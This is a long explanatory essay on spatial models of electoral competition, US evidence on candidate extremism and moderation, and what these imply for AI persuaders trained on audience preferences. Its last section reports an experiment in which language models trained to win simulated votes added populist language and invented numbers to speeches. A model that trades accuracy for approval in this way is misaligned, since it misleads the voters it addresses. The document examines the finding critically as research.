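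*Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) explains why the type of ballot matters. It models an election with only two positions, Left and Right, and works out how large the bloc of Left voters can be before a candidate gains by serving them. Suppose five candidates all advocate Right. If each voter names one favourite, each candidate expects 20% of the vote. A candidate who switches to Left gets the whole Left bloc, so a bloc of 25% is enough to win, with the other four on less than 19% each.

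If voters rank all five candidates and award points in even steps from 1 down to 0, the average candidate gets half a point per voter. A candidate who switches to Left while the other four stay at Right gets a full point from each Left voter and nothing from anyone else, so switching helps only if more than half the electorate wants Left. If voters instead name the candidate they like least, even a majority may have no candidate offering what it wants. If 60% want Left, a lone Left candidate would receive all the negative votes of the other 40%, whereas the four Right candidates would split the majority's negative votes and get 15% each.

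| What each voter marks, with five candidates | Largest bloc that all five can ignore |
|---|---|
| One favourite | 20% |
| A full ranking, with points in even steps | 50% |
| Any number of acceptable candidates | 50% |
| One least favourite | 80% |

Myerson applies the same reasoning to promises of money. Suppose a budget could give every voter 1 euro or pay for a public good worth 3 euros to each of them. If each voter has one vote and four of five candidates promise the public good, the fifth can win by promising slightly more than 3 euros to slightly fewer than a third of the voters, although this leaves most people worse off.

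Anyone who trains an AI persuader on an audience's choices also picks a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. If judges see five drafts and name the best, a draft can win by being the favorite of just a quarter of them. If they rank all five and the developers average the ranks, that quarter's support is not enough on its own, because the other judges' rankings of the draft also count. With only two drafts, both rules pick the same winner.

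Myerson's calculation takes the number of serious candidates as given, which is questionable when each voter has one vote and there is one seat. If A and B have 40% each and C has 20%, some of C's supporters will switch to whichever of A and B they prefer, and C may stop being a serious candidate. Such elections therefore tend to have two serious candidates, and the conditions for two competitors apply again. No similar effect reduces the number of competitors on a social network, where people can follow a minor account without wasting a vote.

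Candidates may also decide whether to run. Osborne and Slivinski (1996), in *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates*, find that in two-candidate races, the candidates' positions are closer together under a runoff system than when the candidate with the most votes in a single round wins. Calvo and Hellwig (2011), in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives under Different Electoral Systems*, predict that when electoral rules give some parties a larger share of seats than of votes, those parties move toward the centre and smaller parties move away from it. Evidence from 13 parliamentary democracies supported the prediction.

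### Candidates who copy past winners

Many real campaigns imitate what worked last time rather than solving for an equilibrium. Tomlinson and colleagues built a model based only on this imitation. Each generation has a very large number of elections. Each election has k candidates and voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Each candidate in the next generation copies the position of a randomly chosen winner from the last one.

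With k = 2 candidates, the one nearer the centre always wins, so a winner can be outside the band from 0.4 to 0.6 only if both candidates are. If positions are evenly spread at first, 80% of candidates start outside the band, and the share of winners outside it falls from 64% in the first generation to 41%, 17%, 3% and then less than 0.1%. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that candidates also converge on the centre when k is 3 or 4, although much more slowly for 4. Candidates never converge on the centre when k is 5 or more.

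The reason is that candidates in the middle get flanked. Suppose that convergence has begun and every candidate is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any two are then less than 1/2 apart, so anyone with rivals on both sides gets less than 1/4 of the vote. The leftmost and rightmost candidates each get more than 1/4, so only they can win.

A candidate exactly at the centre can therefore win only if all its rivals are on the same side. Each rival is equally likely to be on either side, so the chance of this is (1/2)^(k − 2), compared with an average candidate's 1/k chance of winning.

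| Candidates per election | Chance that a candidate at the centre wins | Average candidate's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 6 | 6.25% | 16.7% |

With two or three candidates, those at the centre win more often than average, so more candidates copy their position, but with five they win less often than average and the position dies out. With four, the borderline case, candidates still converge because they gather in two groups on either side of the centre and both groups slowly move toward it. If five or more candidates start evenly spread between 1/4 and 3/4, eventually none remain between 0.34 and 0.66.

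Tomlinson and colleagues have no general proof of where candidates end up in larger fields, so they ran simulations with 100,000 elections in each generation. With five, six or seven candidates, positions tended to gather in two clusters, near 1/4 and 3/4. Eight candidates produced four clusters, which nobody has explained, but larger fields of up to 50 mostly produced two again. The simulations artificially kept the two sides of the line balanced. Without this balancing, the results for six and seven candidates varied more.

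A rough calculation suggests why the clusters stop where they do. If they were at 0.2 and 0.8, a lone candidate at 0.5 would win 30%, while the best-placed member of either cluster would get only about 20%. Other candidates would then copy the centrist and fill the middle again. If the clusters were at 0.3 and 0.7, the centrist would get 20% and the outermost candidates 30%. The two shares are equal when the clusters are at 1/4 and 3/4, so the incentives to move inward and outward balance there.

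The divide between four and five candidates holds under most changes to the model. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that it holds approximately when a small fraction of candidates choose positions at random. In simulations, it also held when voters bunched in the middle or toward the ends, when candidates remembered two or three generations of winners, and when copying was slightly inaccurate. When the number of candidates varied between elections, they converged if most elections had fewer than five. Two changes broke the pattern. When candidates copied runners-up as well as winners, fields of three and four also split into two clusters. When copying errors were larger, typically around 0.1, six candidates formed a single cluster in the centre.

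Fine-tuning a language model on the messages that won is a similar process, and Tomlinson and colleagues point to a known mathematical link between their kind of model and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). In this comparison, the number of competitors corresponds to the number of messages the audience judges together. El and Zou's simulated voters chose between two statements at a time, and in the copying model, messages competing in pairs move to the centre. A developer who shows an audience eight drafts and keeps the favourite may find that the messages split, even if only one persuader is in training.

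The model differs from real AI persuaders in other ways. Candidates in the model all copy from one pool of winners, whereas rival campaigns would mostly learn from their own messages, and a campaign that begins on the left might never have a right-wing winner to copy. Developers may also keep several of the best drafts instead of only the top one, and in the model keeping several is enough to split a field of three. And a language model doesn't copy exactly. After training on winners at 1/4 and 3/4, it might write both kinds of message or something in between, and the simulations with large copying errors suggest that inexact copying could bring the field back together.

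### Competitors with limited reach

In the models so far, each voter goes entirely to the nearest candidate, even if the next one is only slightly further away. Audiences for messages are less decisive. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, Lovett and Fu (2026) let competitors share each member of the audience in proportion to their influence on that person.

A competitor's influence on a listener is 1 when they hold the same position, and it falls along a bell curve as the distance between them grows. The width of the curve, σ, is the competitor's reach. Suppose one competitor is at a listener's position and another is 0.2 away. With a reach of 0.2, the more distant competitor has an influence of 0.61 and gets 38% of that listener's support. With a reach of 0.1, those figures fall to 0.14 and 12%.

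An AI persuader's reach, in this sense, is how far from its own position it can still win people over, rather than how many people see its messages. A persuader that can make its case in terms that suit listeners with different views has a broad reach. Reach is narrow when the messages please only those who already agree or, in effect, when a platform shows them mainly to like-minded users.

If reach is broad enough, all N competitors gather at the audience's average position, which need not be the median. Lovett and Fu prove that this shared position is stable only if

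σ > √((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × σ_B,

where σ_B is the spread of the audience, measured as the standard deviation of its views. An audience with half its members at 0.25 and half at 0.75 has a spread of exactly 0.25.

| Competitors | Reach needed to stay together when the spread is 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 2 | any |
| 3 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 0.236 |
| 100 | 0.249 |

Most of the change comes with the third competitor. Going from three to any larger number raises the requirement by at most 0.073. If Lovett and Fu are right, whether each AI persuader can appeal to people unlike its existing supporters matters far more than whether ten or ten thousand of them compete for an audience.

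The formula reflects how much a competitor can gain or lose by moving. When ten competitors share a position, each has a tenth of every listener's support. One that moves right can win far more than a tenth from listeners on the right, but can lose at most the tenth it has from those on the left. With two competitors, each has half, so the possible gain and loss are equal, and moving only takes the mover further from the average listener.

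A group can also break up even when no member would gain by leaving alone, because once one competitor has drifted right, the others do better by leaning left. For example, if half the audience is at 0.25 and half at 0.75, a group of three competitors with a reach of 0.17 is unstable, although any one of them would lose support by moving alone.

Lovett and Fu studied three competitors and an audience with humps at 0.25 and 0.75. In this case, the threshold is 0.189. At a reach of 0.18, the three competitors took separate positions between the humps. At 0.125, they chased one another indefinitely in 97% of 10,000 runs. At 0.05, two shared one hump and the third occupied the other alone.

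Six competitors sometimes settled with four on one hump and two on the other. Each group took half the audience, so the four got 12.5% each and the two got 25% each. One of the four could have raised its share to about 17% by switching humps, but Lovett and Fu's competitors improve only by small steps, so they never cross the gap. A campaign that tested completely different drafts would probably find the better position.

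To test whether the threshold depends on perfect information, Lovett and Fu also used simple reinforcement-learning agents. Each agent could move left, move right or stay on a grid of 11 positions, and saw only its own position and reward. Three agents separated when reach fell to about 0.169, compared with 0.188 for competitors that followed their payoffs exactly. For six agents, the figures were 0.226 and 0.238. Lovett and Fu think the coarse grid probably delayed the separation slightly. The test shows that crude learners can find the pattern, but it doesn't show that language models would, because the agents wrote no messages and the audience was a formula. The theory covers only small movements away from the shared position by competitors with equal reach.

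With three or four competitors, candidates who copy winners converge in the copying model, whereas competitors with a narrow reach separate in the influencer's game. Only first place counts in the copying model, while the influencer's game rewards every fraction of support, which is closer to how clicks and followers work.

### Several issues at once

Voters usually care about more than one issue, and with just two, there may be no policy that beats every other in a majority vote. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when there is no such policy, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that nobody wants.

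Three voters are enough to show this. Suppose their favourite policies are the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and each voter prefers whichever policy is nearer to their favourite. Voting starts with the policy at the centre, and each new proposal runs against the last winner.

| Policy | Distance from voter 1 | Distance from voter 2 | Distance from voter 3 | Who prefers it to the previous policy |
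|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | |
| First proposal | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 0.54 | 1.48 | 1.11 | 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.08 | 2 and 3 |

After three votes, each decided two to one, the policy is further from every voter than the voters are from each other. All three voters would rather return to the centre.

To get there, someone had to choose each proposal with the destination in mind. Competitors seeking the most votes have no reason to follow that route, since at its end every voter would back a return to the centre. Two AI persuaders might still wander for a while if their owners accepted any message that beat the rival's latest one, instead of looking for the one that beat it by the widest margin.

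Campbell and Ackland's simulation, in which parties keep small changes that win votes, produces more moderate results. With two issues, two parties stay at the centre, while three or more settle on a ring around it. Three form a rough triangle. The ring grows as parties join, and a second ring appears when there are many parties. When voters were evenly spread over a square running from −1 to 1 on each issue, the parties' average distance from the centre was 0.35 for three parties, 0.46 for four and 0.51 for five. The average voter in such a square is 0.77 from the centre, so even five parties were more moderate on average than the voters.

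The ring can appear even when the public agrees on every issue taken separately. Campbell and Ackland built an electorate in which most people were near the middle on each of two issues, but views on the two issues were linked, so the electorate had two peaks on the plane. When only two parties competed, they still went to the centre, but when there were four, they moved out to the peaks. Whichever like-minded pair formed a government would then have had policies away from the middle on both issues.

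These electorates were all symmetric around the centre. In that special case, one policy beats every other and McKelvey's theorem doesn't apply. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the effect of adding parties than about whether two parties would stay in place in an asymmetric electorate.

### Within the audience's range

On a line where everyone votes, no competitor gains by taking a position beyond the most extreme voter. The outermost competitor already has every voter on its outer side, so it can add votes only by moving inward. Flanking pushes competitors away from each other, but it gives them no reason to move outside the range of voters' positions.

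In the copying model's two clusters, candidates are on average 0.25 from the centre, as far as the average voter. If 100 candidates stood in Cox's evenly spaced pairs, the outermost would be at 0.01 and 0.99. Those positions are extreme, but they would be about as common among the candidates as among the voters. To tell dispersion from a drift to extremes, a study of many AI persuaders would have to compare the spread of their messages with the spread of their audience's views. Averaging the messages would miss both, since equal movements to the left and right cancel out.

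Whenever the two clusters form, the winner is still someone most people find too far to one side. The audience that rewards a persuader may also be more extreme than the public. Campbell and Ackland represented activists by giving voters more weight the further they were from the centre, and let people stay home if no party was near them. Even two parties then moved far from the centre, and at the highest settings they moved almost to the edge of opinion. An AI persuader rewarded mostly by its most committed users would be competing for that kind of audience.

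## What human candidates do: the record on divergence

Elections to the United States House of Representatives come close to the conditions of the two-candidate model. Each district elects one member, and most serious contests are between one Democrat and one Republican. The winners then cast hundreds of public votes in Congress, and Democrats and Republicans from similar districts vote very differently. They would vote alike if competition brought both candidates to the median voter. Political scientists have spent decades trying to explain the difference.

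### Placing a candidate on the line

Most studies use roll-call votes, the recorded votes of legislators. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group, scores each member of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. Another common score, DW-NOMINATE, places two members close together if they usually vote the same way, regardless of what the bills contain. Neither score covers candidates who lost. A member who votes against her party's bill because it is too timid also looks the same in the data as one who votes against it because it is too bold. Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) gives the example of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-winger whom DW-NOMINATE rates as more moderate than Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats.

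Questionnaires can reach losers as well as winners, but candidates may refuse to answer or shade their answers. Donation records cover both groups and don't depend on candidates' answers. Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, scores each donor by the average position of the sitting members that donor has supported, then scores each candidate by the average position of his or her donors, weighted by the size of their gifts. Among candidates who went on to Congress, this score has a correlation of 0.90 with DW-NOMINATE. But the score depends on who donates to a candidate, and people also give money for access or out of friendship.

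A newer method, used by Caley and Wertheimer (2026) in *2026 Election Recap I*, trains language models on campaign websites and advertisements to estimate which group in the House each candidate sounds like. For Democrats the scale runs from the Progressive Caucus to the moderate Blue Dogs, and for Republicans from the hardline Freedom Caucus to the Main Street group. The method's weakness is that a candidate who sounds like a Blue Dog can still vote like a progressive. Researchers could score an AI persuader's messages the same way.

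All these methods place candidates on a scale from left to right. None measures inflammatory tone or false claims.

### Legislators and the people who elected them

Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Charles Stewart published an influential study of House candidates in 2001. They estimated members' positions from roll-call votes and compared them with each district's presidential vote. Members reflected their districts, but how closely they did so varied with the district, the election and the period.

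Presidential votes show which of two districts is more conservative, but not whether a member of Congress is more conservative than their district. Bafumi and Herron (2010), in *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism*, solved this with a 2006 national survey that asked people how they would have voted on bills that had come before Congress. The answers let them place voters and legislators on one scale.

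In the 2005–06 Congress, only 4.1% of Democrats with a Democratic representative were further left than theirs, and 8.7% of Republicans with a Republican representative were further right. In the next Congress, the figures were 5.5% and 7.3%. House members were therefore near the edge of opinion among their own party's voters, and even further from opinion in the district as a whole.

Bafumi and Herron found a similar pattern among senators. They compared the senators of 36 states with their state's median voter in both Congresses, and all 144 gaps were statistically significant. In the first Congress, 33 of the 40 senators they could test were also significantly more extreme than the median voter of their own party in the state, as were 31 of 40 in the second.

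When such a seat changes hands, policy moves from one side of the median voter to the other, which Bafumi and Herron call leapfrog representation. The same thing happened in the House as a whole after the 2006 election, when its median member went from being more conservative than the median American voter to being more liberal.

Part of the gap may arise because a single scale averages mixed opinions. A voter who wants to ban abortion and nationalise health insurance lands near the centre, although neither view is moderate. Legislators mostly vote with their party on every issue, so they look more extreme than voters even where they are no more extreme on any single issue. But Bafumi and Herron note that their survey questions may have made voters look more extreme than they are, in which case the true gap is wider.

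### Whether voters change politicians or only choose between them

Candidates whose positions differ might still moderate them under pressure. In the models of Wittman and Calvert, candidates who care about policy moderate to win, and a candidate with weak support has to moderate more. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) tested this prediction in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, using House elections from 1946 to 1995.

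The study compared districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Democrat had barely lost. The two groups were alike in income, schooling and most other respects, almost as if chance had decided who won. The winning party then has the advantage of holding the seat in the next election. If voters influence candidates' positions, a Democrat with that advantage is freer to vote further left, and a Republican challenger in the same district has to move left to compete.

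The advantage also has a purely mechanical effect, because the party that holds a seat is more likely to win it again. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects using 915 cases in which the Democrat received between 48% and 52% of the vote.

1. Where a Democrat had barely won, the district's representative in the following Congress had an ADA score 21.2 points more liberal than where a Democrat had barely lost.
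2. Barely elected Democrats scored 47.6 points more liberal than barely elected Republicans.
3. A narrow win raised the Democrats' chance of winning the next election by 48 percentage points.
4. The mechanical effect is therefore 47.6 × 0.48, or about 22.8 points.

That accounts for the whole 21.2 points, so candidates adjusting their positions explain none of it. Lee and colleagues concluded that voters merely elect policies. They found the same result using DW-NOMINATE scores and a measure of loyalty to the party leadership. Button (2017) repeated the analysis with newer methods and reached the same conclusion, according to the entry *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* in FORRT's database of replications.

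Lee and colleagues suggest that candidates cannot credibly promise to compromise. Once elected, a politician with strong views has little reason to keep a moderate promise, so voters discount it and the candidate gains little by making it.

The 47.6-point gap between members from nearly identical districts is strong evidence against full convergence. The evidence that voters have no influence at all is weaker, because a narrow win changes how safe a seat is without changing its voters. *How Do Voters Matter?* uses redistricting in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, which changed who the voters were. When a district gained Democrats, its representative voted further left, partly because a Democrat was more likely to hold the seat and partly because individual representatives changed how they voted. Both results can be right if politicians respond to who their voters are but not to how safe their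 seats are.

### What an extreme nominee costs a party

American parties choose most of their nominees in primaries, elections held within the party. Hall studied House primaries from 1980 to 2010 in which a relatively extreme candidate and a relatively moderate one nearly tied. He kept only pairs whose positions differed by at least a third of the distance between the two parties' medians in Congress.

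When the extremist narrowly won the nomination, the party's share of the general-election vote was 9 to 13 percentage points lower on average, and its chance of winning the seat fell by 35 to 54 points. The nomination also usually moved the district's votes in Congress away from what the extremist's supporters wanted. For example, after a more extreme Democrat won a primary, those votes became more conservative on average, because a Republican was more likely to cast them. The damage to the party was still as large eight years later.

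In districts safe for the party, the penalty almost disappeared. The two kinds of nominee may differ in ways other than ideology, although Hall found no significant difference in how much they had raised for the primary or whether they had held office before.

The electoral penalty for extremism seems to have shrunk over time. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) reviews work by Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall on state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. When an extremist narrowly won a primary, the party lost 2 to 5 points, and the effect of ideology in 2020 was half what it had been in 2000. The review also covers a study of House elections by Canes-Wrone and Kistner. By 2010–2016, they could no longer distinguish the overall benefit of moderation from zero, although sitting members still gained from it. They suggest the difference arises because voters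 know more about sitting members than about challengers.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

After losing the presidency in 2024, Democrats argued bitterly over how much moderation still helps a candidate. Analysts on both sides use a statistic borrowed from baseball, wins above replacement (WAR), which compares a candidate's result with what a generic candidate of the same party would have got.

Split Ticket finds that in every election from 2018 to 2024, the more moderate a group in Congress was, the better its members did. In 2018 the Blue Dogs ran 4.8 points ahead of expectations and 5 points ahead of the Progressive Caucus. Main Street Republicans did almost 4 points better than the Freedom Caucus. For 2024, Third Way's *Debunking Myths About the Democratic Party* (2025) cites Split Ticket's figures of 3.6 points above expectations for the Blue Dogs and 0.5 for the New Democrats, who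 are in the middle of the party. The New York Times put the advantage of moderates at about 4 points. Morris (2025) disputes that estimate in *The New York Times is wrong about the electoral value of moderation*.

Morris's own estimate is lower. In *Moderation is not a silver bullet*, Morris (2025) estimates that a Democrat who moderated strategically in 2024 could have gained 1 to 1.5 points of vote share. The political scientist Adam Bonica argues in *The New York Times' "Moderation Advantage" Is a Statistical Illusion* that the advantage disappears after adjusting for fundraising and incumbency.

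Whether to adjust for money depends on the question. Suppose moderates do three points better than progressives, and two of those points come from advertising bought with their extra money. Comparing only candidates with equal funds would show a one-point advantage, while comparing all candidates would show the full three. A party choosing a nominee should care about the full three points. But the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *The WAR war and the electoral benefits of running more moderate candidates*, notes that an advantage that comes from money is evidence for a "median dollar" more than for a median voter. Nearly twenty years earlier, he and a colleague estimated that moderation was worth about 2% of the vote, and he now considers 1% plausible.

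Money does not explain the whole disagreement. Writers at The Argument defended the Times's conclusion using Split Ticket's scores, which adjust for money and incumbency. They also accepted one criticism from Bonica and Morris and compared candidates backed by moderate groups with those backed by progressive or far-right groups, so that both sides were well funded.

The results also depend on how "moderate" is defined. Split Ticket sorts members by the groups they join because it considers roll-call scores too noisy to trust. It concedes that Democrats' roll-call scores have almost no correlation with their electoral performance. The scores may be too noisy, but a member's choice of group could also reflect things that voters like and that have little to do with policy.

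To judge how well a candidate did, many analysts use a hypothetical generic candidate as a baseline, adding the same national swing to each district's last presidential result. People's Policy Project's *How Do You Know Which Candidates Performed Well?* (2026) explains the problem with this method. To gain 10 points, a party with 80% of the vote must convert half of the remaining voters, while a party with 20% needs to convert only one in eight. Moderate Democrats often run in Republican areas, so this baseline would make them look stronger than they are.

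Caley and Wertheimer avoid the problem by comparing candidates for different offices within the same precinct. They published their model on the day of the 2026 midterm elections, with 51 predictions about which of two candidates would do better. By mid-November they could check 46 of the predictions, and 35 were right, compared with about 23 expected from guessing. From 2020 to 2024, a typical moderate ran four or five points ahead of a typical candidate from the party's flank. In 2026 that gap narrowed by almost half.

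Their points measure margin, so a 75–25 win counts as two points better than a 74–26 win. The gap before 2026 was therefore only 2 to 2.5 points in vote share, much closer to Morris's estimate than it first appears.

| Source | Elections | Comparison | Gain from moderation, in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | House, 1980–2010 | Far-apart candidates in close primaries | 9–13 points |
| Good Authority | State legislatures, 2000–2022 | Candidates in close primaries | 2–5 points |
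| Morris | House, 2024 | A Democrat who moderates strategically | 1–1.5 points |
| Caley and Wertheimer | State and federal, 2020–2024 | Typical moderate and typical flank candidate | 2–2.5 points |
| Caley and Wertheimer | State and federal, 2026 | Same | A little over 1 point |

The midterms did little to settle the partisan dispute over whether moderate candidates do better. *Moderates Made Democratic Majorities*, from the centrist pressure group Third Way, credits moderates with flipping the decisive seats, while *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, puts their advantage at close to zero. The narrower gap may be partly because the candidates had become more alike. Aronoff (2026), in *Leftists Weren't the Only Ones Who Moderated In the Midterms*, argues that progressives and centrists both softened their positions. One election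 is also a small sample. As Gelman remarks, a baseball player's yearly score rests on more than a hundred games, while a politician gets at most one general election every two years.

Moderation now probably gains a typical candidate a point or two, enough to decide a close race but not most others.

### Why candidates stand apart anyway

If moderation wins any votes at all, parties that want to win should nominate more moderates than they do.

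The evidence is mixed on whether primaries, a common explanation for divergence, push candidates apart. *Candidate Ideology and Electoral Success* (Hall and Snyder, 2015) found that more extreme candidates won more votes in primaries for House seats with no sitting member running, but the differences were small. In state legislatures, according to Good Authority, extremists have kept their advantage in primaries while their disadvantage in general elections has shrunk, so candidates have more reason than before to take extreme positions. *Candidate positioning and responsiveness to constituent opinion in the U.S. House*, which measures district opinion with surveys, reports evidence against the theory that primary voters' positions cause the divergence. Its results fit better with the explanation that candidates have policy goals of their own or need resources from people with strong views.

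Partisan map-drawing is a poor explanation for the distance between House members and their voters. Senators represent whole states, whose borders nobody redraws, and Bafumi and Herron found them just as far from their voters.

Donors are a more plausible explanation for divergence. Bafumi and Herron compared people who had given money to a campaign in 2006 with those who had not. In each group, they looked at voters whose representative came from their own party, and measured how many were more extreme than their representative and how far the average voter was from the representative's position.

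| Voters represented by their own party | More extreme than their member: donors | Non-donors | Average distance from member: donors | Non-donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, 2005–06 | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Republicans, 2005–06 | 13% | 6.1% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Democrats, 2007–08 | 5.5% | 4.6% | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Republicans, 2007–08 | 13% | 3.8% | 0.88 | 1.11 |

In every row, donors were closer to their representative. But people give to politicians they already agree with, so the direction of influence is unclear. Nearly nine in ten Republican donors were still less extreme than their own representative, so representatives did not simply hold the typical donor's position.

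Money from organised interests can even favour moderates. In the close primaries Hall studied, nominating the extremist cut the share of contributions that came from political action committees, which pool money for interest groups, by about 30 percentage points. Whether sponsors reward extremism therefore seems to depend on the type of sponsor.

The evidence that party activists cause divergence is also mixed. In 1973 the political scientist John May proposed that a party's mid-level activists are more extreme than both its leaders and its voters. When Pippa Norris tested this in Britain in 1995, she found the leaders were the most ideological of the three groups.

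Party loyalty helps explain why extremists survive. In 2008 about half of all House districts gave one party's presidential candidate more than 60% of the vote, and Hall found almost no penalty for extremism in districts that safe. Gelman adds that Republicans have recently been able to win Congress with less than half the national vote, which gives them less reason to move toward the centre. Loyalty weakens the pull toward the median, but it doesn't explain why candidates would want to take extreme positions.

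Legislators may be extreme, even though voters penalise extremism, because of who chooses to run. Hall, in an article for the LSE, argues that running for office has become more burdensome and less rewarding, and that this has changed who runs. If moderates mostly stay out, voters who prefer them cannot elect them. That would also explain why winning or losing the advantage of a seat doesn't change how legislators vote. This explanation is partly an inference, because the evidence from close primaries shows which candidates voters prefer but not why moderates don't run.

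### Whose supporters turn out

Hall and Thompson (2018), in *Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?*, found that extremist nominees in House elections raised turnout among the other party's supporters rather than among their own, whose extra votes might have made up for lost moderates, as Ballot Access News' *New Political Science Research Says Extreme U.S. House Major Party Nominees* reports. Wolf and Meir's model predicts the same reaction from the rival's supporters. The political scientist Lynn Vavreck, in a column hosted by UCLA, puts an extremist nominee's total loss at up to seven points of vote share.

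Cutler, Hassell and Reuning reach a different conclusion in a study that Good Authority also reviews, which analyzed surveys of more than 250,000 people between 2010 and 2022. People were more likely to vote for their own party's candidate when they saw that candidate as more extreme. They were also a little more likely to do so when they saw the opponent as extreme, but that effect was smaller. By this evidence, an extremist gains votes in a district full of the party's supporters and loses votes in a district full of opponents.

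Hall and Thompson's approach is better suited than surveys to finding causes. Surveys record how extreme a candidate seems, and keen partisans may perceive candidates differently from people who hardly follow politics and seldom vote. But the surveys cover ordinary elections, while Hall and Thompson's approach relies on close primaries between two very different candidates, which are rare.

### Parties in Western Europe

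Dreyer and Bauer studied parties in eleven West European countries between 1977 and 2016 and found, according to Wolf and Meir, that parties took more extreme positions as their electorates became more polarised. This response weakened as turnout rose. Similarly, Al Yussef found that votes were more polarised in Dutch municipalities with lower turnout. This would happen if people in the centre were the most likely to stay home.

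These results fit the idea that the threat of abstention pulls parties toward the extremes, but they do not establish it, because places with low turnout differ in many other ways. Wolf and Meir also object that both studies measure the level of turnout, whereas candidates in their model respond only to how strongly turnout changes with the stakes.

Having more parties does not make all of them more extreme. Calvo and Hellwig found that the same electoral rules can draw some parties toward the centre and push others away from it. The positions of American legislators show that having only two parties does not guarantee moderation either.

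### From politicians to AI persuaders

AI persuaders would face some of the same rewards. An audience that supports its own side whatever it hears gives a persuader no reason to moderate, whether the persuader is a person or a language model. The source of a campaign's money also matters. A campaign that trains a model to bring in individual donations is training it to appeal to people who, in Bafumi and Herron's data, are closer to the party's legislators than other voters are. Training it to please political action committees might instead make its messages more moderate.

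Personal conviction is less likely to make AI persuaders diverge. A language model has no career to give up in order to run, and its owners can set it to argue for the median voter's position as easily as for any other. If human divergence comes mainly from who chooses to run, persuaders whose positions aren't fixed in advance could converge more than politicians do. But most will probably be used by candidates who already have positions, and their messages will then diverge as the candidates do. A model also can't make a moderate promise credible, because voters who doubt that a politician will keep it have no reason to believe it just because a machine wrote it.

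The size of the reward for moderation also matters. Suppose a more moderate message would win 51% of voters in a direct comparison with a less moderate one. A campaign would need about 10,000 responses before that one-point margin above 50% was twice the standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. With a smaller audience, a training process could easily fail to detect the advantage of moderation and select for something else that moves more votes.

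## Experiments that train language models to win simulated votes

A campaign could train a persuader on voters' reactions very cheaply. In El and Zou's experiment, training one model took an hour or two on a single graphics processor. They presented the paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The title refers to a pattern they believe they found, in which language models that compete for an audience win more of it and behave worse.

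### From a biography to a trained model

El and Zou used 2,048 biographies of real candidates for the US Congress, half for training and half for testing. They told two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write speeches that were as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. For each training biography, the model wrote two speeches, and El and Zou trained it on the one that most of twenty simulated voters preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the voters. In a second version of the training, the model also learned from the voters' written thoughts. Each trained model then wrote speeches from the test biographies, and the voters compared them with speeches by the untrained model.

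The voters' personas came from a collection of character profiles. One is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, whose profile mentions Kansas, her dog and her aunt and uncle, but no politics.

To look for side effects, El and Zou had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, check whether each speech used charged populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", and whether it contained any number that was not in the biography. They call such numbers disinformation.

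| Model | Share won against the untrained model | Populist language | Numbers not in the biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, trained on winning speeches | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, trained on voters' thoughts too | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama, untrained | | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, trained on winning speeches | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, trained on voters' thoughts too | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

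All four trained models beat their untrained versions, and all four used more populist language and more new numbers.

El and Zou's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. The gain is Llama's, from the second version of the training, and the two increases are Qwen's, from the first. Qwen gained only 2.4 points with those increases. Llama's 4.9-point gain came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism, or about 14 more speeches with new numbers and 20 more with populist language, out of 1,024.

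Neither question quite matches its label. A correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere would count as disinformation, but an invented endorsement would not. "Fight for the people" counts as populist even though it attacks nobody. Some of the biographies are already combative. In the one that El and Zou print, David Kustoff of Tennessee promises to fight mandates and challenge how Washington works. Such language may help explain why GPT-4o found populism in about a quarter of the speeches before any training.

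Some speeches clearly became more inflammatory. For one candidate, the untrained model's speech praised a defender of the Constitution and named no enemy. After training, both versions included a warning about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This shows a change in tone, but nobody measured positions, so it is unknown whether the candidate's policies moved too.

### How firm the increases are

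The increases are small for the number of speeches. If each speech counts as an independent observation, none of the eight increases in the table reaches two standard errors. Comparing speeches written from the same biography would be a more sensitive test. All eight changes go in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, but this repeats only the grading, not the training. People who graded 20 speeches for each question agreed with GPT-4o on 18.

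El and Zou got better evidence by repeating everything with a second audience, voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in the city or the country. Populist language rose again, by 14% to 25%. Disinformation did not change on average, falling by 12% in one of the four trained models and rising by 2% to 8% in the others. Yet these models' win rates were 4.0 to 7.1 points above 50%, a larger gain than the first set's, so invented numbers do not explain their success.

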